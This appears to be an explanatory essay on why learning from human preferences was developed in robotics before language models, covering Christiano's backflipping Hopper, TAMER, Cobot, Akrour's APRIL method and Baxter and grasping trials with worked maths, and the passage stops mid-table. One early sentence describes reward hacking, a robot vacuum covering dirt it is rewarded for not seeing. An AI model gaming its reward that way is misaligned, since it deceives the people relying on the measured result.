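# Why machines learned from human preferences in robotics before language models

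## Teaching by comparison: the basic ideas and the order of events

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer wrote in advance. It became widely known through ChatGPT and other chatbots, but by then researchers had been using people's judgements for years to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the basic techniques to robotics and control engineering, which deals with steering machines and physical processes.

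In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip or showing the robot how to do one. Instead, a person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers made 900 such comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and by the end of training the robot could flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

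An agent is whatever acts, here the program that controls the robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off, and one possible policy is "on below 70, otherwise off". A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did during a run or a short clip of one, such as 65 degrees, heater on, 66 degrees, heater on. A reward function is a formula that scores the agent's behaviour. Lambert's example gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise.

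The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Researchers usually count later rewards for a little less. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning one point at each of three steps in a row gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. The thermostat starts out switching the heater almost at random, and training makes the actions that led to more points more likely. Training depends on the reward, so someone has to supply one.

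### Four ways to tell an agent what to do

Traditionally, a designer writes the reward function by hand. One line is enough for a thermostat, but for a robot that should scramble an egg, the designer has to express success in terms of what the robot's sensors measure, and it is far from clear how. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe several problems with this approach. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up, a failure known as reward hacking. Designers also add points to guide the agent along the way, and these can conflict with the points that define the goal. When a task has several goals, the designer must decide how much weight to give each without knowing the right weights. Some outcomes ought to count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms can't handle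 infinite values, so the designer has to make up a finite one. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a study of medical treatment in which the death of the patient carried a reward of −60, a number that seems hard to justify over −50 or −600.

A person who cannot write the goal down may be able to demonstrate it. In imitation learning, the agent copies the recorded actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function that the demonstrator seems to have been maximising, and the agent trains on that function. The person doesn't have to write the reward function, but too many functions fit the same demonstrations. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag point out in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that a function which gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal,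 including the demonstrator's, so researchers must add conditions that exclude such answers.

Demonstration also requires a person who can do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and robots with too many moving parts for a simple set of controls. Kaufmann and colleagues note that agents trained this way struggle to do better than the person they learned from, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

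Knox and Stone themselves proposed using numerical grades. In their system, TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses a button or says "yes" or "no", and the software converts the signal into a positive or negative number. The software learns from these numbers to predict the person's grade for any action in any situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted grade. The person needs no skill at the task but must be able to judge whether it is going well. The person has to grade while the agent is acting, though, and nobody can grade every action of an agent that acts several times a second. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make the grades drift.

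Something similar had already happened to Cobot, a software character in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Cobot talked with users, who could reward or punish it. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months. The average reward fell during that time, but this did not mean Cobot was getting worse. It learned the tastes of the users who had clear ones, while satisfied users tended to stop sending any signal and others grew bored with behaviour they had once liked.

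Comparisons remove the need for a scale, because the person only looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, not by how much or how to improve either. Fürnkranz and colleagues take an example from chess, where annotators mark positions with symbols that mean "white is better" or "white has the upper hand". The order of the symbols is clear, but nobody can say what percentage of games each one corresponds to. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

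The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries very little information. A rating could in principle carry more, but Wirth and colleagues consider it an open question whether people can provide the extra information reliably. It therefore helps to choose each new comparison so that its answer will be as informative as possible, which is called active query selection.

### From choices to a score

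An agent cannot directly maximise answers to "which is better?" Some methods adjust the policy directly until it agrees with the answers. The more common approach today is to use the answers to train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgements instead of written by hand. This makes the method practical, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch, and a reward model can score every moment of it. Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than one per cent of what their agents did.

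The usual link between choices and scores is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R1 be the total reward that the model gives to the first clip, and R2 the total for the second. Then

P(first preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(R1) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R1. Suppose the totals are 3 and 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, and 20.1 / 27.5 is about 0.73. The prediction is that a person will pick the first clip about 73 times in 100.

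The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R1) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(R2 − R1)). Totals of 103 and 102 therefore give 0.73, just as 3 and 2 do. Equal totals give one half, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players gives the probability that one beats the other. No number of comparisons can show whether a clip is good in absolute terms, because adding the same amount to every total leaves all the predictions unchanged. Multiplying the totals does change the predictions. Doubling 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 raises the probability to 0.88, which amounts to assuming that the judge picks the clip with the higher total more consistently.

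Training the reward model uses the rule in reverse, estimating the unknown totals from people's known choices. A program adjusts the model to make those choices as probable as possible. In the example above, if the person picked the first clip, the penalty for the prediction is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picked the second, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the adjustment is larger. The agent then practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards from the reward model. People judge some clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

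The rule assumes that a single number can sum up each clip. Fürnkranz and colleagues doubted this for medicine, where one course of treatment may be better than another in one respect and worse in another, and their framework allows two trajectories to be unranked relative to each other. Christiano and colleagues let their judges decline to compare two clips and left those cases out of the data. They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, however obvious the choice. This lowers the 0.73 probability to 0.71.

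### Two names

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced this kind of learning independently in 2011. Both presented it at the same European machine-learning conference. In France, Akrour and colleagues wanted to train swarms of small robots. In Germany, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) started from the kind of feedback available, noting in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* that many applications have no natural numerical rewards but do allow qualitative judgements. The French group learned to rank whole policies, and the German group learned to rank the actions available in a given situation. Within a year both were calling the approach "preference-based" reinforcement learning, which became the usual name. In a preliminary survey from 2013, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz still found it unclear how the approach related to neighbouring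 ones.

The term RLHF came a decade later. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to papers on language models from 2021 and 2022, where it at first meant the same thing as the older name. They note that the paper by Christiano and colleagues used the older name, though other researchers routinely cite it as a founding work of RLHF. Some writers use the older name only for methods that adjust the policy directly, while others also use it for methods with reward models. RLHF now also covers learning from numerical grades, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language.

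The field's starting date depends on how it is defined. Learning from comparisons began in 2011, and robots were a prominent reason for it. A broader definition that covers any kind of human feedback would include Cobot, which learned in a chat room, and would put the start at least ten years earlier.

### The order of events

The outline below uses the broader meaning. For events from 2018 onwards, it relies on Lambert's history, which focuses on the work that led to ChatGPT, and on *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023).

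- **2001:** Isbell and colleagues report how chat users trained Cobot with rewards and punishments.
- **2009:** Knox and Stone publish TAMER and show that people without technical training can teach an agent by grading it.
- **2011:** The French and German groups separately propose learning from preferences.
- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues combine comparisons with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots.
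- **2018:** Jan Leike and colleagues propose reward models as a general approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.
- **2019:** Researchers train a language model on people's choices among batches of four passages of text.
- **2020:** Researchers apply the method to summaries and switch to comparing two at a time.
- **2022:** OpenAI uses RLHF to make models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT.
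- **2024:** Lambert and others coin "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.
- **2026:** Lambert's textbook appears in print, and treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

It seems odd that robots and simulated bodies learned from human preferences before language models did, since comparing two paragraphs takes only a reader, with no robot, simulator or video. The 2019 work on language models came eight years after the two papers of 2011, and ChatGPT came three years after that.

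In the early papers, researchers explained their use of human feedback mostly by pointing to rewards that were hard to specify or arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues gave the same reason in 2017 and added a concern that AI systems would optimise objectives at odds with human values. The early papers therefore fit badly with the common account that researchers took up human feedback to make AI safe and companies later used it to make products that people like. Whether the motive moved from safety to products, or safety became a concern only later, depends on what researchers wrote at each stage.

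There are three candidate explanations for why robotics came first. The first is the one roboticists gave. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote in *APRIL* that an expert in swarm robotics can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do. The second is that simulated control offered trials that were easy to run, known scores to check results against, and ready-made algorithms, which Lambert and colleagues say RLHF borrowed from control theory. The third is that text had to wait for models that could already write, since RLHF for language starts from a model pretrained on a large body of data, whereas a simulated robot can start from random movements.

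## First explanation: robots had goals that no one could write down or demonstrate

The roboticists' own explanation is strongest for swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots have to achieve something together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag came to learning from preferences through this field. Symbrion, a European project on robot swarms (2008–2013), funded Akrour's work, and Sebag's *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (2013) uses swarms to introduce the method.

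Akrour and colleagues compare programming a robot swarm to designing an ant so that the colony gets a given job done. The designer can say what the colony should achieve without knowing what any one ant should do next. A reward function normally scores an agent's actions at each moment. In a swarm, nobody knows which actions by which robot to reward, because the goal is defined only for the group.

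Demonstration also fails in swarm robotics, because a person would have to take the place of one robot, with its few short-range sensors, while the others moved around it. Usually the person also doesn't know the right behaviour. Sebag's slides include the line "No demonstrations in swarm robotics".

Engineers often get round such problems with a simulator, which lets a program try thousands of behaviours easily. For swarms, the computation needed for simulation grows faster than the number of robots. Real robots also differ slightly from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, so physical trials vary considerably and no simulation matches them closely. These difficulties also affect inverse reinforcement learning, which needs some model of the effects of the robot's actions.

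A person can still watch two runs and say which came closer to the goal. The robot produces both runs, so it can perform them, whereas a human teacher might demonstrate a movement that the robot's body doesn't allow. But people tire of answering, so Akrour and colleagues limited themselves to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred judgements.

### Fitting a score to rankings

Preference-based policy learning, a method from 2011, repeats four steps. The robot carries out a policy while a person watches, and the person ranks this run against the earlier ones. A program fits a score to the rankings. The robot then practises alone, looking for a policy with a high score, and shows the person the best one it finds.

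Each policy was a small neural network that turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors, using 121 adjustable numbers called weights. Akrour and colleagues fitted the score to a description of the robot's behaviour rather than to these weights, because people's preferences concern what the robot did. The person's ranking would also have been hard to predict from the weights, since a tiny change in them can make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, after which it may end up somewhere else.

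At every time step the program records ten values, the eight sensor readings and the two motor commands. If they differ from every stored combination by more than a set amount in at least one value, the program stores them as a new "sensori-motor state". It then describes the run with a histogram of the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. Nobody labels the states, and the program is not given the robot's position or its distance from the goal, which a real swarm robot wouldn't have either.

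Every state *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and a run that spends a fraction *u*ᵢ of its time in state *i* scores

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

This is the average weight of the states the robot passed through. The weights therefore form a simple reward model, which gives the robot a fixed reward for each moment it spends in a given state.

To find the weights, the program uses a ranking support vector machine, a technique that Thorsten Joachims had earlier applied to search engines. It requires the better run of each pair to outscore the worse one by at least 1. Among the weights that achieve this, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Because people may contradict themselves, it can also fall short of a requirement and pay a penalty:

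minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σξ, subject to J(better) − J(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for each pair

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ξ is the shortfall for a pair, and C sets how heavily shortfalls count.

Suppose a robot has been in only three states: open floor, a wall to one side, and a wall straight ahead. It spent its time in these states in the proportions (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) during run A and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) during run B. The person prefers B. The difference B − A is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the smallest weights that make B score 1 higher than A are (−1, 1, 0). With these weights, A scores −0.6 and B scores 0.4.

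The robot now searches for a higher score and finds run C, with proportions (0, 0.6, 0.4), which never crosses open floor and scores 0.6. The person sees it driving into one wall after another and still prefers B. The program must now put B ahead of C as well, although C scored 0.2 more than B under the old weights. The smallest weights that satisfy both answers are (1, 3, −4). With them A scores 0.2, B scores 1.2 and C scores 0.2, so B leads each of the others by 1. The weight on open floor, which was negative before, is now positive. Akrour and colleagues expected such reversals, because a state can look valuable early in training and lose its value once the person has seen better runs.

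A state that the robot has never visited has a weight of zero. If the robot sees the way out of the maze for the first time in run D, that adds nothing to D's score. A robot that followed the score alone would therefore stay among familiar states. Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for runs that visit different states from any earlier run. The program raised the bonus after an improvement and lowered it after a failure.

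To search for a better network, the program made seven random variations of the best one so far, ran each to obtain its histogram, kept the best and started again. In the maze experiment it did this ten times between questions to the judge, so nobody had to watch those 70 runs.

### One robot in a maze, then two robots

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and averaged every result over 41 repetitions. Instead of a person, a simulated judge answered the comparisons using a known score.

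In the maze, a robot had to reach a target zone from the opposite end. Its infrared sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked the same. A run lasted 2,000 steps, about twice what a perfect controller needed. The robot first reached the target after the judge had seen 39 policies on average. A search that used the judge's preferences directly, without a learned score, needed 140. The learned score reduced the number of policies the judge had to see by filtering out unpromising ones first. A version that fitted the score to the network's weights did no better than the direct search, which supports the decision to fit it to a description of the robot's behaviour instead.

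In the other experiment, which was closer to a swarm, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other. The robots could hardly distinguish each other from obstacles with their sensors, and under most policies they wandered, so they were rarely close together. The learned score reduced the number of questions about tenfold.

Akrour and colleagues also tried a search that ignored the judge's preferences and always showed the run least like the earlier ones. On a grid of sixteen squares, where there was little to try, this search found the best policy after about 20 runs, compared with about 30 for their own method. In the maze and with the two robots, where there was more to try, it did worse than the direct search.

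The method saves the judge's time but needs many runs from the robot. At 70 unwatched runs per question, a robot that reaches the target at the 39th demonstration has practised roughly 2,600 times. That is easy in a simulator, but it wears down a physical robot, and Sebag's slides list hazards and fatigue among the problems of letting a robot explore.

### APRIL: choosing what to show

In 2012, Akrour and colleagues replaced the bonus for unfamiliar states, which was a rule of thumb, with active query selection in a method they called APRIL. They also simplified the person's task to comparing each new run only with the best one so far.

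Many different sets of weights usually fit the answers given so far, and each would score a new run differently. APRIL takes all of them into account. For a candidate run x and the best run so far, b, it uses a quantity known as the expected utility of selection:

EUS(x) = the average, over all sets of weights that fit the answers, of the higher of J(x) and J(b)

The formula uses the higher of the two scores because the person will keep b if x is worse. Suppose two sets of weights are still possible and equally likely, and b scores 1.0 under both. A cautious candidate scores 1.2 under both, so its expected utility of selection is 1.2. A bold candidate scores 2.0 under one set and 0.2 under the other. Its plain average is 1.1, but its expected utility of selection is (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, so APRIL would show the bold one. If the person rejects it, APRIL has used only one question and has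 ruled out one set of weights.

Nobody can compute this average exactly when there are hundreds of states, so APRIL approximates it. It fits the ranking support vector machine twice, once as if the person had preferred x and once as if they had preferred b. The two resulting sets of weights, w⁺ and w⁻, stand in for all the others. APRIL then judges how likely each answer is from F, the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. A large F means that the weights had to grow a lot to fit all the answers, which suggests that few sets of weights agree with that answer. The approximate value of showing x is

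J⁺(x) / F(w⁺) + J⁻(b) / F(w⁻)

where J⁺ and J⁻ are the scores under the two sets of weights. On artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, this came close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled sets of weights. It became less accurate as the dimensions increased, and choosing at random caught up. Sebag's slides put practical problems at more than 1,000 dimensions, well beyond that test.

Akrour and colleagues then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems. One was the mountain car, a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill. The other was a cancer-treatment simulator that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng built for *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009) to test whether reinforcement learning could discover good dosing plans from trial data. Each virtual patient has a made-up, generic cancer, with a tumour size and a toxicity level,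 and each month the program chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises the toxicity, and over time each makes the other worse.

In APRIL's version of the equations, leaving out random noise, a patient who starts with a tumour of 1.3 and no toxicity has a tumour of 0.7 and toxicity of 0.73 a month after a full dose. After half a dose, the tumour is still 1.3 and toxicity is 0.13. The total is 1.43 either way, because the full dose shrinks the tumour by as much as it raises toxicity. The benefit of the higher dose comes later, since dosing can stop once the tumour is gone. One of Zhao and colleagues' virtual patients received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, was cured in the third month, and then needed very little.

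To train their program, Zhao and colleagues had to put numbers on these outcomes. They gave 15 points for a cure, −60 for a death, and 5, 0 or −5 for smaller changes. Fürnkranz and colleagues found the −60 hard to justify, and Zhao and colleagues themselves wrote that it was unclear how different numbers would change the treatment plans.

Cheng and colleagues had already used a version of the cancer simulator with four possible doses. The APRIL experiments allowed any dose between 0 and 1, doubled the treatment to twelve months and added random noise. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after about seven rounds on the mountain car. APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons on both, while a general-purpose evolutionary search never did. But inverse reinforcement learning had a large advantage, because its demonstration was the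 best of 1,000 trajectories. Sebag concluded that showing a robot the target behaviour is worth about 15 yes-or-no answers. This estimate comes from two small problems, and the researchers attributed inverse reinforcement learning's slower result on the mountain car to the lack of expert-designed state descriptions, which it normally has.

### Where the swarm argument is weaker

In these experiments someone did write the goal down, because the simulated judge needed a rule. Akrour and colleagues used these four, and gave reproducibility as the reason for having a program do the judging:

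| Test | Run that the simulated judge preferred |
|---|---|
| One robot, maze | The one that came closer to the target or reached it sooner, with a tie if the gap was under 50 units of distance or 50 steps |
| Two robots, arena | The one in which the robots covered more floor tiles while within 100 units of each other |
| Mountain car | The one that reached the top soonest or, failing that, came closest to it |
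| Cancer treatment | The one with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months |

The tests therefore measure how quickly the method recovers a goal that somebody already knew, not whether it works for a goal that nobody can state. The cancer rule brings back the problem it was meant to avoid, because counting a unit of tumour as exactly as bad as a unit of toxicity is also a choice of numbers, and no easier to defend than −60.

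The rule for the two robots scores a group goal in a single line, so the claim that nobody can write a reward for a swarm holds only in a narrower form. The designers could score the result of a run, because someone looking down on the arena can count the tiles at the end. But they had no way to reward each robot's steps, which would help ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither robot can count the tiles itself with sensors that reach 6 cm, and the total doesn't show which turn of which robot earned it.

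The argument about simulators has a similar gap, because Akrour and colleagues presented a method for robots without a simulator but tested it in one. Wirth and colleagues, including Akrour, point out in their 2017 survey that methods which search directly for a policy need so many runs that researchers often assume a simulator is available. The learned score does not depend on a simulator, but the robot's unwatched practice is much easier with one. Trials on physical robots came later.

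The researchers took up preferences because of swarm robotics, but no one had yet trained a swarm this way. Their experiments used at most two robots, and Sebag's 2013 talk listed the extension to swarms as future work.

The claim that an onlooker can rank the runs seems the safest of all, but the 2011 and 2012 experiments did not test it with people. A real onlooker cannot count floor tiles at a glance. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, took up the problem in 2013. They expected people to make mistakes, or lose interest, when two runs were equally bad, as early runs tend to be. Their new model let the chance of a correct answer rise in a straight line with the difference between the runs:

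P(better run preferred) = ½ + z / 2δ, for a difference z smaller than δ

In this model, the person always picks the better of two behaviors when the difference in their value is greater than δ. If δ is 1, a difference of 0.5 gives the right answer three times in four. Akrour and colleagues had the robot allow for δ changing after each answer, since people's preferences and their understanding of the task can change.

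In a simulated grid world, Sebag found that when a robot mistook a competent teacher for a poor one, it asked less informative questions. These were also harder to answer, so the teacher made more mistakes. Sebag also conceded that watching long runs is boring. The teachers in the grid world were programs, but in the group's other 2013 experiment a person judged a physical robot. Akrour (2024) wrote in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that most research in the field had still relied on simulated users, and that little was known about how well they matched real ones.

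### Most robots are not swarms

Even if this explanation is right about swarms, they are only a small part of robotics, and it is false for several other kinds of robot. By 2011 researchers had used demonstrations to teach helicopters aerobatics, to help four-legged robots walk and to train a humanoid. For driving, inverse reinforcement learning could start from a few obvious quantities, such as the car's average speed and how often it left the road. The problems used to test APRIL could also be demonstrated, since inverse reinforcement learning had the good trajectory it needed to learn from.

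Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker claim that applies to many more robots. They argue that people can write a reward for a complex robot task, but that it often has several terms that an expert must tune by hand. A robot arm that fetches a cup might earn points for getting closer and lose points for straining its motors or passing too near a person, and each term needs a weight. If the penalty for straining the motors is too high, the arm may learn to stay still, and if it is too low, the arm may reach the cup but wear itself out. Akrour describes this tuning as trial and error, because a slight change in the rewards can produce a large change in behaviour.

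A designer who tunes reward weights by hand trains the robot, watches it, decides whether it has improved and changes a number. The designer is already comparing behaviours, but has to guess how each comparison should change the weights. In preference-based learning, a program works this out from the comparisons. That seems to me the best argument for the method in ordinary robotics, and it applies even when the goal can be written down but is annoying to write well.

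The evidence that comparisons save labour is weaker. The 2016 algorithm of Wirth and colleagues did well on four standard problems. On one of them, the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that has to swing itself up, its typical result after 15 rounds with about one comparison each was −211, against −385 for an earlier method (closer to zero is better). But these problems had known rewards, and a program used them to make the comparisons. The researchers also tuned three settings by hand, using the preference tasks themselves, so some of the tuning had moved from the reward to the learning method. The number of comparisons needed also rises steeply with larger neural networks. Akrour estimated in 2024 that methods using deep networks needed 500 or more, which he called unrealistic to ask of a user.

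The hand-tuning argument also applies beyond robots, as the cancer simulator shows. Nobody has a formula for a good paragraph either, so people who worked on text had at least as much reason to want a method like this. Christiano and colleagues put both of the French group's papers in the line of work they built on, and gave much the same reason for wanting comparisons when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag were explaining why they had turned to preferences, so using their motive to explain why robots came before language is an inference. That motive accounts well for roboticists' interest, but it leaves open why the same difficulty did not lead to the same method for text.

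## Trials on physical robots, and how many comparisons they needed

Between 2011 and about 2020, several groups trained physical robots from people's judgements, or tested methods meant for such robots in simulation. Where they counted the judgements, the total was usually only five to thirty, partly because the researchers had prepared a great deal in advance.

### A prosthetic arm graded by key press

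A powered artificial arm turns electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into movement. The signals differ between people and change over time, so clinicians often have to recalibrate the arm. A wearer may also want a movement that is hard to express as control settings, such as zipping up a new backpack. In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues proposed letting the wearer train the arm by approving or disapproving of what it did (*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*).

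Researchers recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied person, who reached out, relaxed or pulled back an arm at ten-second intervals. A program used these signals and the angles of an artificial elbow and wrist to set the speed of both joints 200 times a second. A person watched the artificial arm on a screen and pressed keys to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten minutes of training, the artificial arm held the right positions most of the time, even with signals from a different day.

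The arm on the screen was a simulation, and the researchers had used the physical arm only in preliminary tests. They also knew the goal, because the screen showed the trainer the target position. In a separate experiment, the program also learned from a simple rule that rewarded it when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. With a human trainer, some of the learned positions were consistently a little off, which Pilarski and colleagues attributed to the trainer's own view of how well the arm was doing. These offsets count as errors in this test, but a wearer might want an arm that adapts to personal taste.

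The key presses trained the policy directly, with no reward model, so the person had to watch the arm the whole time it was learning. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) later extended the method to cases where a person controls the robot and trains it at the same time.

### Comparing whole runs of an e-puck and a Nao

The French group's first trial with a human judge used the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had one e-puck drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. Swarm robots sometimes have to dock with each other to form a larger machine, and this was a simplified version of that task.

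The e-puck robot's camera image was reduced to 16 states: five distances combined with three directions, plus "nothing in sight". The robot could stay still, move forward or back, or turn left or right. A policy assigned one of these five actions to each state, so there were 5¹⁶ possible policies, or about 150 billion. The robot carried out a policy for 80 time steps while a person watched. The person then touched its front sensors if the run was better than the best one so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and put the robot back at the start.

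The researchers judged the runs themselves. They repeated the experiment five times, and the robot reached its target every time after five judgements. In one repetition, the judge mistakenly preferred a run that had spent much less time at the target. That mistake raised the weight for "nothing in sight" above all the others and made the next policy worse, but the robot recovered after one more judgement.

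Five judgements were enough to search 150 billion policies because the researchers had also given the robot a table of how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. Without moving the robot, a program could use this table to calculate the best policy for any set of weights on the states. A version of APRIL's selection rule that allowed for mistakes then chose which policy to show. Akrour and colleagues report that the demonstrations took almost all of the time.

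In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues presented the method as a new way of programming, in which the user only judges what the computer produces. They tested it on a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, which had to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. Each run had ten steps, with three possible actions at each. The program estimated its table from 1,000 random steps. On average over five repetitions, the robot needed 10 judgements with 13 states and 24 judgements with 20 states. The researchers do not state whether a person or a program judged the Nao, but they used a program as the judge in their simulated grid-world and pole-balancing tests.

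Those simulated tests suggest that the number of judgements depends less on how hard a movement is than on how well the researchers describe it beforehand. Balancing a pole on a cart took two judgements and keeping a bicycle upright took 15, but finding the way across a grid of 25 squares took 30. On the grid, the program described each run by the time spent in each square but had no information about which squares were neighbours, and the researchers blamed this for the slow result. For the pole, it used nine features, and one close to the balanced position received the highest weight.

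### Correcting the path of a robot arm

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to move groceries at a checkout. Software can already plan a path that avoids collisions, but people also care about how the robot moves. For example, it should keep knives away from people and carry heavy items around fragile ones instead of over them.

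For each task, the planner proposed several paths and a program ranked them by its current score. The user could click on the first path in the list that was better than the top one, or take hold of the physical arm and move one point of the path to a better place. The new path only had to be better than the old one, because each correction counted as a comparison between the two. The researchers compare this to a search engine, whose users would struggle to name the best page but can easily click on a better result.

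The score was a weighted sum of features of the path, and the program updated it by a simple rule:

new weights = old weights + (features of the corrected path − features of the proposed path)

Suppose there are only two features, the knife's distance from the nearest person and the height of the path, and both weights start at zero. The robot proposes a path with features (0.2, 0.5), and the user corrects it to (0.6, 0.5). The difference, (0.4, 0), becomes the new weights. The program now gives higher scores to paths that keep the knife further from people, while the weight on height is still zero.

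Five people from outside the project trained Baxter on ten tasks. They were satisfied after about three clicks and two arm corrections per task, which took 5.5 minutes on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their own results 3.8 and the other users' results 3.6 on average.

The researchers also measured how well several methods ranked paths that an expert had rated, with 1 as a perfect ranking. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the learned scoring function averaged 0.89, hand-written rules 0.57, and a planner that ignored preferences 0.40. A method that treated every correction as the ideal path averaged 0.45, because the corrections contradicted one another. The improvement therefore seems to have come from treating each correction only as better than the previous path.

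Baxter did not need to practise, because the planner supplied the paths. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), a later study, used the PR2 robot as well as Baxter.

### Grading grasps

A planner can calculate where an arm will go, but not whether a box will slip out of the robot's fingers. Grasping is one of the most studied tasks in robotics, but it still had no reliable measure of success in 2014, according to *Active Reward Learning* by Daniel, Viering and colleagues. Without cameras, their robot arm had to use its five-fingered hand to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars.

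Daniel and colleagues asked for grades between −1000 and 1000 instead of comparisons. A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, whereas the psychologist George Miller had concluded that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about something that varies in one dimension, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. They did not try comparisons on the same robot hand, so their trial doesn't show whether grades are better in practice.

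The reward model was a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for a new case from similar earlier cases and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Its inputs were the forces at the fingertips. After every 15 grasps, the program picked the one that seemed most likely to beat the best so far. It asked for a grade only if its uncertainty about that grasp was more than three times the estimated noise in the person's grades, in which case the robot repeated the grasp for the person to judge.

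In each of three trials, the robot made 150 grasps and learned to pick up the box every time. The person gave 6 grades in one trial and 12 in another. In the remaining trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The robot had to find a different grip, which produced unfamiliar forces, so the program requested more grades, bringing the total to 27.

With a hand-written reward based on the same forces, the robot usually picked up the box but did not keep it the right way up, so the grades reflected something the researchers' formula had left out. The robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the grades from the first box trial. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) added a trial in which a real robot swung up a pendulum.

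### Choosing questions about driving

Most people can drive, but few can demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre on request or give it a numerical score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues instead asked people to compare two driving trajectories. Their program generates both trajectories from a model of how cars move, including the other cars on the road, so the comparisons can include situations that have never occurred.

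The program starts with all the reward functions the person might have and chooses the question that should rule out the most. Suppose there are only six candidates, and each scores a clip on speed and on the gap to the car ahead, with two weights that add up to 1. In clip 1, the car is fast and close to the one ahead, with 8 for speed and 2 for the gap. In clip 2, it is slower and further back, with 4 for speed and 6 for the gap.

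| Weight on speed | Weight on gap | Score of clip 1 | Score of clip 2 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | Clip 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 | Clip 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | Clip 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | Clip 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | Clip 2 |
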